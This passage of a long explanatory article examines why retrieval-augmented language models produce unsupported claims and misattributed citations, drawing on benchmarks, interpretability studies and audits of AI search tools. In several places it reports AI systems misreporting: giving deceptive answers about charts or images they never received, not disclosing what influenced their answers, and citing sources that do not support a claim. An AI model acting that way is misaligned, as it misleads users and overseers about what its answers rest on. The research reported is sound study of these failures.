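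- With insufficient context, both wrong answers and abstentions became more common. The leading models were still right 35% to 62% of the time, which leaves 38% to 65% for wrong answers and abstentions together. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained more than Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, and was right less often.
- Without any documents, Gemini abstained on every question, Claude on 84.1% and GPT-4o on 34.4%. Wrong answers therefore cannot have exceeded 0%, 15.9% and 65.6%. With documents, abstentions fell to 18.6%, 52% and 31.2%.

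Retrieval is partly meant to reduce abstentions, since documents make more questions answerable. But Gemini abstained on every question when it had no documents, so every wrong answer it gave with them replaced an abstention. Joren and colleagues suggest that any context at all may make a model more confident, though they did not test this. Gemini could surely have answered some of the questions correctly without documents, so the wording of the prompt probably mattered too.

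Memory does not explain all the correct answers that models give when the context is insufficient. Some remained after the researchers removed the questions that a model could answer without documents. A guess on a yes-or-no question has a 50% chance of being right, and in other cases the passages supplied one missing fact that the model could connect to what it already knew. The automatic labels for whether context is sufficient also contain errors.

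These models date from 2024. The closest thing to a replication with newer models is PFaithBench, from *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked each question twice, once with sufficient context and once with only the key information changed so that the text no longer answered the question. They tested 27 open-weight models (which anyone can download), 12 of them with reasoning both on and off, for 39 configurations in all. The table gives averages over the benchmark's four parts for some of them.

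| Model | Answered on insufficient context | Abstained on sufficient context |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 23.0% | 7.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.7% | 8.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.6% | 7.7% |
| Qwen3.5 9B, reasoning off | 32.1% | 5.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B, reasoning on | 17.3% | 8.6% |
| Qwen3.6 27B, reasoning off | 27.9% | 6.4% |
| Qwen3.6 27B, reasoning on | 56.6% | 2.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 12.2% | 48.4% |

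In 34 of the 39 configurations, answering without enough information was the more common error. Turning on reasoning raised the rate of this error in 10 of the 12 models tested both ways. Qwen3.5 9B was the clear exception. Olmo 3 7B made the opposite error, refusing almost half of the questions it could have answered, so its low rate in the first column deserves little credit.

Zhang and colleagues also trained models on different mixtures of data. Training on more examples with answers made the models better at answering, but they also answered more often without support. Training on more examples of abstention had the opposite effect. The tendency to answer therefore seems to come partly from what developers reward.

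The prompt's instructions also affect how often a model makes unsupported claims. Mohammadi gave Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B questions in three parts, with reference material that often covered only one or two of them. When the prompt only presented the material, Claude made an unsupported claim on 71% of the uncovered parts and Llama on 90%. When he added one sentence telling the model to answer only from the material and to point out any part it did not cover, the rates fell to 0% and 6%, or 2% and 9% under a stricter judge model. The pilot had only 30 cases, all written by one person, but the effect is too large to be an accident of the sample.

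All three of these 2026 tests included Llama 3.1 8B. When instructed to stay within the context, it answered without support at most 3% of the time in Setiawan's test, 6% in Mohammadi's and 49% in PFaithBench. The passages probably explain much of the difference. Mohammadi left out whole subjects, which made the missing information easy to notice, whereas PFaithBench removed one detail from a text that otherwise fitted the question. Setiawan's low figure is encouraging because his distracting passages were real search results, but his test also required models to label every response "answer" or "abstain", a choice many deployed systems do not force.

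### Files and images that never arrived

Sometimes the evidence is missing entirely, because an upload failed or a search tool returned an error. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models notice this by asking questions about images in 20 categories, from medicine to everyday scenes, after removing the images. Models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 described visual details with no sign of doubt more than 60% of the time on average. With extra instructions of the sort evaluators commonly add, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time.

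Models can give very specific descriptions of images they never received. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro for diagnoses from five kinds of medical image without supplying any, 200 times for each kind, and its answers included heart attacks and melanoma. They also found that models scored worse when told that there was no image and asked to guess than when they answered as if they had seen one. On six standard benchmarks, four leading models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy without any images. A good score or a detailed description is therefore poor evidence that a model received the image.

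OpenAI ran a similar test on its own models, using questions from CharXiv, a benchmark about scientific charts, with every chart removed. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that o3 gave a deceptive response 87% of the time and GPT-5's reasoning model 9%. When every call to the browsing tool returned an error, the rates were 61% and 11%. While training GPT-5's reasoning model, OpenAI had removed important content from requests and disabled tools, and had rewarded the model for admitting that it could not do the task.

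The improvement on missing images did not last. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published four months later, reports a rate of 34.1% for GPT-5.1. For GPT-5.2, the rate was 88.8% when the prompt set a strict output format, such as "Only output an integer", and 54% when the format was lenient. OpenAI partly attributes the increase to a conflict between following the format and abstaining. That could explain the gap between the two formats, but not the rise from 34.1% to 54% under the lenient format. With broken browsing tools, GPT-5.2's rate remained at 9.1%, so training against one kind of missing evidence may not protect against another. The baseline safety evaluations in OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) estimate deception on ordinary traffic and do not include the missing-image test, so they do not show whether the problem persisted.

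A wrong file may be harder to detect than a missing one. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), training stopped the model from making up descriptions of blank images, but also made it refuse some valid ones. The trained model still made up some descriptions when it received a real image of the right type that was not the one in the question.

### How far retrieval is to blame

The evidence is weak for the claim in Redgate's article that hallucination in a RAG system is primarily a retrieval problem and not an inherent flaw of the model. Joren and colleagues found that models gave wrong answers even when the context was sufficient, and they conclude that better retrieval alone cannot solve the problem. Some of those answers counted as wrong only because the source disagreed with the benchmark's reference answer, but others came from models that failed to combine facts in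 the context. The models in FACTS Grounding also failed often with the right document in the prompt. Mohammadi removed nearly all the unsupported claims about what the passages did not cover by changing one sentence of the prompt and keeping the passages the same.

Many errors occur only when the search misses the evidence and the model answers anyway. Correcting either failure would prevent the error, so it makes little sense to assign a percentage of the blame to the search. But when the search returns an order that has been superseded and the model reports it faithfully, only a better search or a better-maintained collection can prevent the error.

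| Failure | Can better search fix it? | Would abstaining on insufficient context prevent the error? |
|---|---|---|
| Rule separated from its exception | Yes, if the system retrieves both parts | Usually not, because the rule looks complete |
| Superseded order, or one that applies elsewhere | Yes, if the search uses dates, status and scope | No, because the order answers the question |
| Passages on the topic without the answer | Yes, if the answer is in the collection | Yes |
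| Evidence spread over many documents | Partly | Yes, if the model notices that the list is incomplete |
| Document missing from the collection | No | Yes |

Developers can improve a search by adding keyword search or a reranker. Keyword search finds exact strings, such as model numbers and error codes, that vector search tends to confuse with similar ones. A reranker is a second model that reads the query together with each of the top 20 or 50 passages and reorders them. It can lower the rank of a passage that is on the right topic but doesn't contain the answer. Redgate says rerankers reduce hallucination by up to 20%, but again gives no data.

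A reranker that scores only for relevance would still rank the superseded order highly, because it covers what the analyst asked about. Filtering out superseded documents before ranking would leave the current order first, with its score of 0.96, but only if someone had recorded that it replaced the earlier one.

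## When the model departs from passages that were correct

Even if the filter works and the current route order is now the first passage in the prompt, the model can still write something the order does not support. The failures in FACTS Grounding all occurred with the right document in the prompt.

### How a correct passage becomes an unsupported claim

What a model learned in training can override a correct retrieved passage. Suppose the passage, from a new report, gives a fuel depot's capacity as 2,000 tonnes, after a fire destroyed some of its tanks. If the model's training data often mentioned the depot and always gave the older figure of 5,000 tonnes, the model may write 5,000.

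The model can also add details from training that don't contradict the retrieved text. In claim 4 of the depot summary, for example, it names a brigade. The reports don't give a name where a reader would expect one, so the model supplies a name that often appeared near the depot's in its training data.

Merging two passages can produce a statement that neither makes. Suppose one report records that a convoy left the port on Monday, and another that a convoy reached the depot on Wednesday. The model writes that the journey took two days, although the reports don't show that it was the same convoy. Both passages raise the probability of the words in that sentence, and the formula for the answer's probability doesn't identify which passage contributed which word. An analyst who checks either the departure or the arrival will find a report that matches it.

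A model can drop a hedge or a condition, for example by turning "Deliveries will probably resume on Friday if the bridge reopens" into "Deliveries resume on Friday". In the earlier refund example, the search cut off the exception, but here the prompt contains the whole sentence. Tight length limits probably make this worse, because qualifications are the easiest words to cut. In intelligence reporting, the "probably" may be exactly what the analyst wanted to convey.

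The answer may present a claim as fact when the passage only reports that somebody made it. If a passage reports that a militia claims to have destroyed six fuel trucks, then under the "according to" test it supports only the statement that the militia made the claim, not that anyone destroyed the trucks. Legal research tools make a similar mistake when they present a litigant's argument as the court's ruling.

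Sometimes the prompt contains everything needed for the answer, but the model works it out wrongly. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials it answered 2 or 3 instead of 1. One difficulty is that the model receives the word as a few tokens, such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", rather than as letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out and counted correctly. Similarly, a RAG system might retrieve the correct facts that there were six trucks on Monday and that two left on Tuesday, then answer that five remain. No improvement to the search would prevent this kind of error.

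The model may miss a relevant passage in a long prompt. If the search returns 40 passages and the 23rd contains an exception to the route order, the model may give the order without the exception.

### When memory and documents disagree

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares several studies of conflicts between a model's memory and the documents it is given, which have reached very different results. In a 2021 study, researchers swapped one name for another in a passage, and models kept the memorised answer 47% of the time. In a 2024 study that used fluent passages written to support the new answer, models followed the text 96% of the time. In a 2022 study, models that received 50 to 100 passages gave the memorised answer less than 3.6% of the time.

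The quality and amount of evidence explain much of the difference. A passage with one swapped name may still contain details that fit the old name, so it is weak evidence for the new one. A model should therefore be more likely to replace a memorised figure when it is given a report that explains the fire and describes the surviving tanks than when it is given a table with only the number 2,000.

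Facts that change over time can also make a model's memory inconsistent. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes conflicts between memory and context from conflicts within memory, which arise when the training data contains contradictory versions of a fact. If some of the training data described the depot before the fire and some afterwards, the model's answer may be unstable even before it receives a document.

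A model should follow the text only when the text is correct. Suppose a typist adds a zero and a report gives the depot's capacity as 50,000 tonnes. A model that learned the correct figure in training but follows the report will repeat the error, and its answer will pass a test of grounding. Setiawan's altered passages led small models to repeat errors in this way.

Newer models may be somewhat better protected against false passages, but the evidence is mixed. *DenialRAG* (2026), a paper on planting false documents in RAG systems, notes that models often follow a retrieved passage if it is coherent and appears authoritative, but suggests that stronger or more recent models may resist because they check it against memory. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* cites a test in which GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% on tasks that call for the model's own knowledge, but only 33.7% when the prompt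 contained highly plausible text that conflicted with that knowledge. A recent model may therefore reject a bare false assertion but still accept a well-written one.

Overruling documents more often can make a model less accurate. Suppose the retrieved passages and the model's memory disagree on 100 questions, with the passages right on 90 and memory right on 10. A model that always follows the passages makes 10 errors. If it instead gives the memorised answer on a random fifth of the questions, it avoids 2 of those errors but adds 18, for a total of 26. Departing from the passages improves accuracy only on questions where memory is more likely to be right, and these may be rare when the passages come from internal files.

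A better answer would give the report's figure and add that it is ten times the usual one, so that the reader could check the report. But a strict judge could mark the warning as unsupported because no passage contains the usual figure, so a grounding test may penalise the most useful answer.

### Long prompts

*Lost in the Middle* (Liu et al., 2023) found that models used a relevant passage best when it was near the start or end of the prompt, and often missed it in between. Developers responded by placing the highest-ranked passages at the start and end of the prompt. The models in that study are several generations old, and current ones accept far longer prompts, up to 2 million tokens in some cases.

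Vectara's results on longer articles suggest that length still matters for newer models, but they do not show whether position is responsible. To isolate position, a tester has to ask the same question with the same passages and change only the order of the passages. A company can run this test cheaply on its own system, which is safer than assuming that the 2023 dip has persisted or disappeared.

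Adding passages can reduce some errors and increase others. The 2022 result with 50 to 100 passages suggests that a model is less likely to fall back on a memorised answer when it is given a lot of evidence. But with more passages, the model also has more exceptions to overlook and more chances to merge reports about different events. In the test by Joren and colleagues, extra text soon stopped making more questions answerable, so beyond some point adding passages increases these risks for little gain.

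*FACTUM* (Dassen, Kotula and colleagues, 2026) describes a related risk of "attribution drift", in which the link between the text and its sources weakens as the model writes. This would affect a report of several pages more than a short answer, even with the same passages in the prompt.

### Evidence from inside the model

When an answer contradicts a correct passage, the model may have failed to extract the passage's information, or extracted it and then lost it. The answer alone does not show which happened, so researchers have tried to find out by measuring the model's internal computation.

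Current language models are mostly transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. The model keeps a vector for each token, and each layer adds two things to it:

$$\mathbf{h}^{l} = \mathbf{h}^{l-1} + \mathbf{a}^{l} + \mathbf{f}^{l}$$

Here $\mathbf{h}^{l}$ is the token's vector after layer $l$. The term $\mathbf{a}^{l}$ comes from the attention heads, which gather information from earlier tokens, including those in the retrieved passages. The term $\mathbf{f}^{l}$ comes from a feed-forward network, which works on one token's vector at a time and stores much of what the model learned in training. The last layer's vector determines the probabilities for the next token. So an attention head can carry "2,000" forward from the report on the fire, and a feed-forward network in a later layer can push the probabilities back towards "5,000".

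In *ReDeEP*, Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) looked for this pattern in Llama 2 7B, an open model, using answers from *RAGTruth*. They first measured how much each attention head's contribution reflects the passages. For every token in an answer, they took the 10% of passage tokens to which the head gave the most weight, averaged their final vectors, and scored the head by the cosine between that average and the vector of the token being written. A high score means the model is writing something close in meaning to the text the head attends to. Of the model's 1,024 heads, 1,006 had higher average scores in faithful answers than in hallucinated ones.

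They then identified the copying heads. A head copies if attending to a word raises the probability of writing the same word, which can be estimated from the head's weights. The heads that copied strongly were often the ones whose scores best separated faithful from hallucinated answers, with correlations of 0.41 and 0.46 on two measures.

To measure the use of stored knowledge, Sun and colleagues converted the token's vector into next-token probabilities just before and just after each feed-forward network. Their score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of probabilities, which is 0 when they are identical and at most 0.69. If a network lowers the probability of "2,000" from 80% to 50% and raises that of "5,000" from 20% to 50%, the score is about 0.05. In the later layers, scores were higher in hallucinated answers. Sun and colleagues call the networks whose scores correlated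 most strongly with hallucination "Knowledge FFNs".

Their detector combines the two measures:

$$H(t) = \alpha \sum_{l \in F} P_t^{\,l} \;-\; \beta \sum_{(l,h) \in A} E_t^{\,l,h}$$

For token $t$, $P$ is the stored-knowledge score of each network in the set $F$, and $E$ is the context score of each copying head in the set $A$. The positive constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ weight the two sums. A high total means that the token depends heavily on the feed-forward networks and little on the passages.

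Because correlations do not establish a cause, the researchers also replaced the attention pattern of the 32 strongest copying heads with random noise and, separately, multiplied the output of five Knowledge FFNs by ten. Both changes reduced the probability of faithful answers much more than the same changes to neighbouring heads and networks did. This shows that faithful answers depend on these components. It is weaker evidence about ordinary hallucinations, because a tenfold increase in a network's output does not occur in normal use.

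Sun and colleagues tested a gentler intervention that was closer to ordinary conditions. Whenever the detector's score passed a threshold, they strengthened the copying heads and weakened the Knowledge FFNs for that token. GPT-4o rated the resulting answers somewhat more truthful.

They also checked where the heads were attending when the model hallucinated. In 77.5% of cases, according to GPT-4o, the heads were attending to the right part of the document. So in most of these failures, the model had picked up the relevant text but lost it before writing. Llama 2 accepts only 4,096 tokens, so this percentage could be quite different for a prompt with hundreds of pages.

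### How well the explanation holds up

Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, found a serious problem with the detector's results. *RAGTruth* contains three kinds of task, and Llama 2 7B hallucinated in 86% of its answers when turning structured data into text, 52% when answering questions and 46% when summarising. A detector can therefore score well just by recognising the task. The table gives the detector's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random hallucinated answer above a random faithful one. Random guessing would give 0.5.

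| Model | Data to text | Question answering | Summaries | All tasks together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.75 |

For Llama 2 7B, a rule that labels every data-to-text answer a hallucination and every other answer faithful scores 0.71, almost as high as the detector. On SQuAD, a different set of questions, the detector's score falls to 0.52.

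The same imbalance could have distorted Sun and colleagues' comparison of faithful and hallucinated answers, on which they based their account, because the two groups contained different mixtures of tasks. It does not affect the interventions, which compared components on the same faithful answers, in the same way.

Dassen and colleagues then found nearly the opposite pattern for citations. They measured the size of each feed-forward network's contribution when Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters wrote a citation number. The contributions were larger when the citation was correct. They conclude that stored knowledge can corroborate a passage as well as compete with it.

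The two findings conflict less than they seem to. A citation number is a different kind of token from the content of a claim, and neither measure records the direction of the change. A network gets the same Jensen–Shannon score whether it shifts probability from "5,000" to "2,000" or the reverse. Sun and colleagues also found that when the model could answer correctly without documents, its copying heads made better use of the passages and its Knowledge FFNs added less. Memory that agrees with the text seems to help, so a high level of recall from memory is not in itself an error.

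Individual components can also change roles. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes earlier work in which heads that favoured the context and heads that favoured memory switched roles when the degree of conflict changed slightly. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) argues that the small set of heads that copy from long prompts changes while the model writes. An intervention that strengthens a fixed list of heads may therefore work for one question and fail for another.

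These results come from small open models, and there is little reason to assume the details apply to frontier models. Dassen and colleagues found that the pattern changed between a model with 3 billion parameters and one with 8 billion. In the smaller model, attention and feed-forward contributions pointed in similar directions when citations were correct. In their best detector for the larger model, correct citations were associated with less aligned contributions. Outside researchers cannot repeat the measurements on GPT-5 or Gemini because the developers do not release the weights. Frontier models also contradict and embellish documents in their prompts, though the internal cause may differ.

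### Tracing an answer to its context

Several methods from 2026 try to show which passages a sentence came from. In *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (Bouke, 2026), a second model scores the finished answer with the passages in its prompt and then again without them. The measure for a sentence of $n$ tokens is the average change in log-probability:

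$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big[ \log P(y_i \mid y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}, x, z) - \log P(y_i \mid y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}, x) \Big]$$

If "six" has a probability of 80% with report B in the prompt and 10% without it, that token contributes about 2.1. If the brigade's name has a probability of 30% with the reports and 28% without them, it contributes only 0.07, which suggests the name came from memory. Removing one passage at a time also shows which passage mattered most.

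Bouke tested six scoring models, the largest with 14 billion parameters, and obtained an AUC of 0.717 to 0.745 for detecting unsupported sentences in *RAGTruth*. The method was weakest for short answers to factual questions, where the scoring model could often predict the answer without the passages. The method needs only the text, so it can be applied to answers from a closed frontier model, but it then measures how much the scoring model depends on the passages, not how much the model that wrote the answer did.

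Hu and colleagues instead work backwards through the network, dividing each output token's score among all the earlier tokens so that the shares add up to a constant total. In Llama models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, hallucinated fragments drew more on the answer's earlier text and less on the documents. They suggest that the model generates the fragment as connecting text, which only has to fit what came before, when the fragment should carry information from the source. In the depot summary, "have arrived" would then depend more on the words "The fuel trucks" than on either report.

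A low score from a tracing method does not prove that a passage is irrelevant. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) trained models on documents that they later placed in the prompt. The passages supported the answers just as well as before, but the model no longer needed them, so removing them had little effect. They tested four tracing methods, including ContextCite. On Llama 3 8B, the agreement between each method's ranking of the passages before and after this training was only 0.36 to 0.43, where 1 means identical rankings. A high ContextCite score means that the answer becomes less probable when the source is removed, not that the model attended to it (*Tokengeist*, 2026).

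A claim can also depend on a passage without being supported by it. The claim that the convoy took two days would become much less probable without the two reports, so a tracing method would connect it firmly to both, even though they do not support it.

Asking the model which documents it used is no substitute for these measurements. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) found that frontier models usually did not disclose when a user's suggestion had changed their answer. Training a model to acknowledge the influence in its reasoning raised the accuracy of its statements there to 0.74, but accuracy in its final answers stayed at 0.50, which is chance. Documents may not work the same way as suggestions, but a model's account of which documents it used deserves similar caution.

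### Do training and scoring reward guessing?

Kalai and colleagues, three of whom work at OpenAI, explain hallucination by the way developers train and score models. The first part of their argument concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a large body of text. They show that producing valid statements is at least as hard as telling valid statements from errors:

$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2 \cdot \text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

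Here $\text{err}$ is the share of the model's output that is wrong, and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is how often the same model, used as a classifier, misjudges whether a statement is valid. $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and $\delta$ measures how poorly calibrated the model's probabilities are, which is usually small after pretraining. A person has one correct birthday and 364 wrong ones, so the middle term is tiny. If the classifier misjudges 10% of birthday statements, nearly 20% of the birthdays the model produces will be wrong. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) had already argued that a model which predicts text well should hallucinate even under ideal conditions.

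In the second part, Kalai and colleagues explain why later training does not remove the errors. Most benchmarks award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". At 60% confidence, a model's expected score is 0.6 points if it answers and zero if it abstains, and even at 5% confidence answering has the higher expected score. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstention and the tenth gave only partial credit. They propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in the instructions and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 90%, the deduction is 9 points, so answering at 60% confidence has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3 points and the model should abstain.

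Kalai and colleagues state that this also holds for systems with retrieval, because the scoring still rewards a guess when the search doesn't produce a confident answer. Their argument is persuasive for cases where the retrieved passages don't contain enough information to answer the question. Even FACTS Grounding, a benchmark meant to measure whether the provided text supports an answer, rewards guessing, because it fails evasive answers and its judges miss some unsupported ones.

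The argument explains much less when the right passage is in the prompt. If the passage gives "2,000 tonnes", the model gets the point for writing 2,000, so scoring doesn't encourage it to guess 5,000. Scoring might still encourage some of the other errors, such as dropping a qualification. If the reference answer is "Friday", a grader may give full marks to "Friday" and none to "probably Friday, if the bridge reopens".

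There are other reasons for doubt. The proof shows that guessing is the best strategy under such scoring, but not that benchmarks taught models to guess. In Mohammadi's experiment, adding one sentence to the prompt removed nearly all the unsupported answers, which shows that the tendency to guess is not deeply fixed. Developers can also reward abstention without waiting for leaderboards to change, as OpenAI did with GPT-5's reasoning model.

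But these results partly fit the argument. The threshold that Kalai and colleagues propose is itself an added instruction, and OpenAI's results improved when it changed what it rewarded. GPT-5.2's regression on missing images is also consistent with their warning that many tests rewarding an answer can outweigh a few tests of honesty.

For RAG, the proposal would have to apply its threshold to how likely it is that the passages support the answer, rather than to the model's confidence that the answer is correct. Otherwise, a model that is 95% sure from memory that the depot holds 5,000 tonnes would clear the 90% threshold even though its answer contradicts the report in its prompt.

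## When a real source is cited for something it does not say

Claim 3 in the depot summary is that the fuel trucks have arrived. It cites report B, which is a real document about trucks at the depot but doesn't mention fuel. How a misattribution like this arises depends on how the system attaches its citations.

### How a system attaches citations

Many systems number the passages in the prompt and instruct the model to cite them as it writes. The model predicts each citation number as it would any other token. After writing "The fuel trucks have arrived", it is likely to cite report B because that report also places trucks at the depot, but nothing in this step checks whether the report says the trucks carried fuel.

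A citation number also doesn't show how much of the sentence it covers. A model might write "Six fuel trucks are at the depot" and cite report B, which supports the claim that six trucks are there but not that they are fuel trucks. A model can also put citations on the wrong part of an answer. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks how long Gabby is in a coma in *The Choice*. The answer has two citations for the word "novel" and three for the title, which the user had already supplied, but none for "three months". If all five are accurate, the answer has perfect citation precision even though the fact the user asked for has no citation.

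Other systems write the answer first and look for sources afterwards. The model may answer from memory, or it may read retrieved passages and write an answer without citations. In either case, a later search finds a passage to cite for each sentence, independently of any earlier retrieval. If this search ranks passages by similarity, the system can cite a document that contradicts the claim. "Imagery shows eight trucks at the depot" and "Imagery shows six trucks at the depot" share six of their seven words, so report B would probably be the best match for claim 5. Searching with a finished sentence also favours documents that agree with it. A search for "The depot holds 5,000 tonnes" is likely to rank old reports with that figure above the new one about the fire.

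Some systems instead copy the relevant words out of a passage, write a sentence based on them, and show the reader both. A program can confirm by exact matching that the quotation appears in the document, which rules out invented wording but not misleading cuts. In report A, a local source expects fuel trucks at the depot within the week. If a system extracts only "fuel trucks at the depot within the week", the quotation is accurate but omits "expects", and the model may then write that the trucks came this week. Even with a complete quotation, the model can write a sentence that claims more than the quotation does.

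### Supporting a claim and producing it

A cited document can support a claim without having influenced it. Wallat and colleagues call a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful only if the model also retrieved the document and the document had a causal effect on the statement. They use the term "post-rationalization" for cases where a model answers from memory and then finds a document that agrees.

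Wallat and colleagues give the example of a question about Germany's capital. One retrieved document states that the capital is Berlin, and another praises Berlin's night life. A model that used the first document and cites it has given a faithful citation. A model that already had the answer and only looked for a document containing "Berlin" might cite either one, though only the first supports the answer. When both models cite the first document, their answers look identical. Wallat and colleagues say that citations added after the answer are unfaithful by design, because the step that adds them has no access to how the model arrived at the answer.

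Wallat and colleagues therefore tested a system that had a better chance of being faithful: Command-R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to give answers with citations. Its prompt template has it judge which documents are relevant, choose which to cite, write an answer without citations and then write one with them. They gave it questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real user queries, with five Wikipedia passages for each. They then took a short phrase that the model had supported with a citation, usually two to four tokens such as "Emperor penguin", appended it to a different document and asked the question again. The bare phrase adds no facts, so they took a citation of the altered document as a sign of post-rationalization.

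| Document that received the phrase | Questions | Cited after the change |
|---|---|---|
| A random document | 1,344 | 12% |
| One the model had judged relevant but not cited | 702 | 57% |
| One the model had cited for something else | 829 | 55% |

The model did not always repeat the phrase when it answered again. It repeated the phrase in 936 cases, and the 12% is 116 of those.

The figure in the paper's abstract, "up to 57% of the citations", is the rate of unfaithful citations for one model under one condition, with a phrase planted to provoke the error. It is easy to misread as the share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful. The experiment also doesn't show that the answers came from memory. A model could rely on its documents throughout and still choose poorly which to cite, and it might easily pick a passage about penguins that ends with "Emperor penguin". Wallat and colleagues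 acknowledge that the test assumes the planted text doesn't change the model's internal process, and that checking this would require looking inside the model.

The result is better evidence that matching words attract citations, especially in documents on the right topic. The model largely ignored the phrase in random documents, where a reader would have spotted the error at once, but cited it much more often in related documents, where a wrong citation looks plausible.

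An analyst who finds a claim in the cited report has verified it, whether or not the model used the report. Post-rationalization matters more when the model's memory and the document disagree. If the model produces a figure of 5,000 tonnes for the depot's capacity from memory and then searches for a document on that subject, it may cite the report on the fire, which gives 2,000. Post-rationalization can also create false corroboration. Two citations after a sentence suggest that the claim came from two sources, but the model may have taken it from memory and then found two documents with matching words.

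### Why a working link hides the error

*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, distinguishes between whether a cited source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the user's purpose. A list of links usually shows only that the sources exist. To check whether a source supports the claim, the reader has to open the document, find the relevant passage and compare the two. The reader has to do the same to catch case law that a legal research tool has misattributed.

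Invented references are much easier to catch than real sources cited for claims they don't make. Early versions of ChatGPT had no search component and often made up titles, authors and links. Wallat and colleagues describe these inventions as relatively easy to spot. A librarian can look up a title, and a program can request a thousand links and list the ones that return an error page. A program can't catch misattributed claims this way, because their links all work. If a person needs five minutes to check each citation, checking a thousand takes about 83 hours.

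In *Prompt matters*, a study of chatbot answers about Peyronie's disease, two reviewers opened every cited source and recorded whether it was genuine and whether it contained the cited information. One of their four categories is a real source that lacks the cited information, which is a misattributed claim. Another is a link that leads to a different source from the one named, but one that contains the information. That error would mislead a reader about who made the claim without making the claim unsupported.

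Retrieval should reduce the number of invented references, since the system can copy its links from the search results. If the developer also filters out dead links, which are the only kind of bad citation readers could have noticed for themselves, the remaining citations will all look equally sound, and the links will work when readers click on them.

In the Reuters Institute's Digital News Report 2026, only 4% of respondents say they always or often click from a chatbot to the original source, compared with 19% for search engines, according to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*. The 4% is a share of all respondents, and only about one in ten uses chatbots for news in a given week, so the share among users is probably higher.

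### Audits of search tools and medical answers

In 2023, Liu, Zhang and Liang published *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, an early audit of the citations in AI search engines. Wallat and colleagues cite it for the point that citations make claims easier to verify but do not necessarily prevent hallucinations. Later audits have examined how well this works in practice.

SourceCheckup, by Wu and colleagues (2025), tested whether the sources cited in medical answers supported the statements in those answers. According to *When fluency outpaces provenance*, valid links did not ensure that an answer was fully supported, even when the model used retrieval. SourceCheckup is the most direct of the audits described here because it checks only for support, one statement at a time.

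Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in March 2025, describes a test of eight AI search tools by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University. The researchers chose ten articles from each of 20 news publishers and copied an excerpt from each article. They gave every excerpt to each tool and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and link, for a total of 1,600 queries, or 200 per tool. The task was easy by ordinary standards, since they used only excerpts for which a Google search returned the original among its first three results.

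The tools gave incorrect answers to more than 60% of the queries. Perplexity had the lowest error rate, 37%, and Grok 3 the highest, 94%. ChatGPT identified 134 articles incorrectly, expressed doubt in only 15 of its 200 responses and never declined to answer. Copilot was the only tool that declined more questions than it answered. DeepSeek credited the wrong source for 115 of its 200 excerpts.

Many of the links were also broken or invented. Grok 3 cited a link that led to an error page for 154 of the 200 prompts, and Gemini did so in more than half of its responses. Grok often invented the link even when it had identified the right article. A search component therefore doesn't guarantee real links, although most of the other tools produced far fewer bad ones.

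The Tow Center tested whether a tool could trace a text to the document it came from, not how often a cited page fails to support a claim. Tracing a text is similar to attaching citations to finished sentences. The news test was harder because the tools had to search the whole web and some publishers had blocked their crawlers, but it was easier in that the text was a word-for-word excerpt. A system that cites its own sentences usually has to match a paraphrase. The Tow Center ran each query only once, in February 2025, so repeating the test would give somewhat different numbers even with the same tools.

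### The news assistants study

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, was the largest of these audits and looked at complete answers. Twenty-two public broadcasters in 18 countries collected answers to the same 30 news questions, in 14 languages, from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity between 24 May and 10 June 2025. Journalists then rated 2,709 of the answers without knowing which assistant had written which. They judged sourcing separately from accuracy, context, opinion presented as fact, and editorial comment that the assistant had added.

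Overall, 45% of the answers had at least one significant issue. This widely circulated figure covers issues of any kind, so it is not a rate of misattribution. Significant sourcing issues affected 31% of answers, and significant problems with facts or quotations affected 20%. The table gives the breakdown by assistant, calculated from the counts in the study. Its last column covers only factual accuracy, not faulty quotations.

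| Assistant | Answers rated | Significant sourcing issue | Lesser sourcing issue | Significant factual inaccuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 675 | 72% | 13% | 14% |
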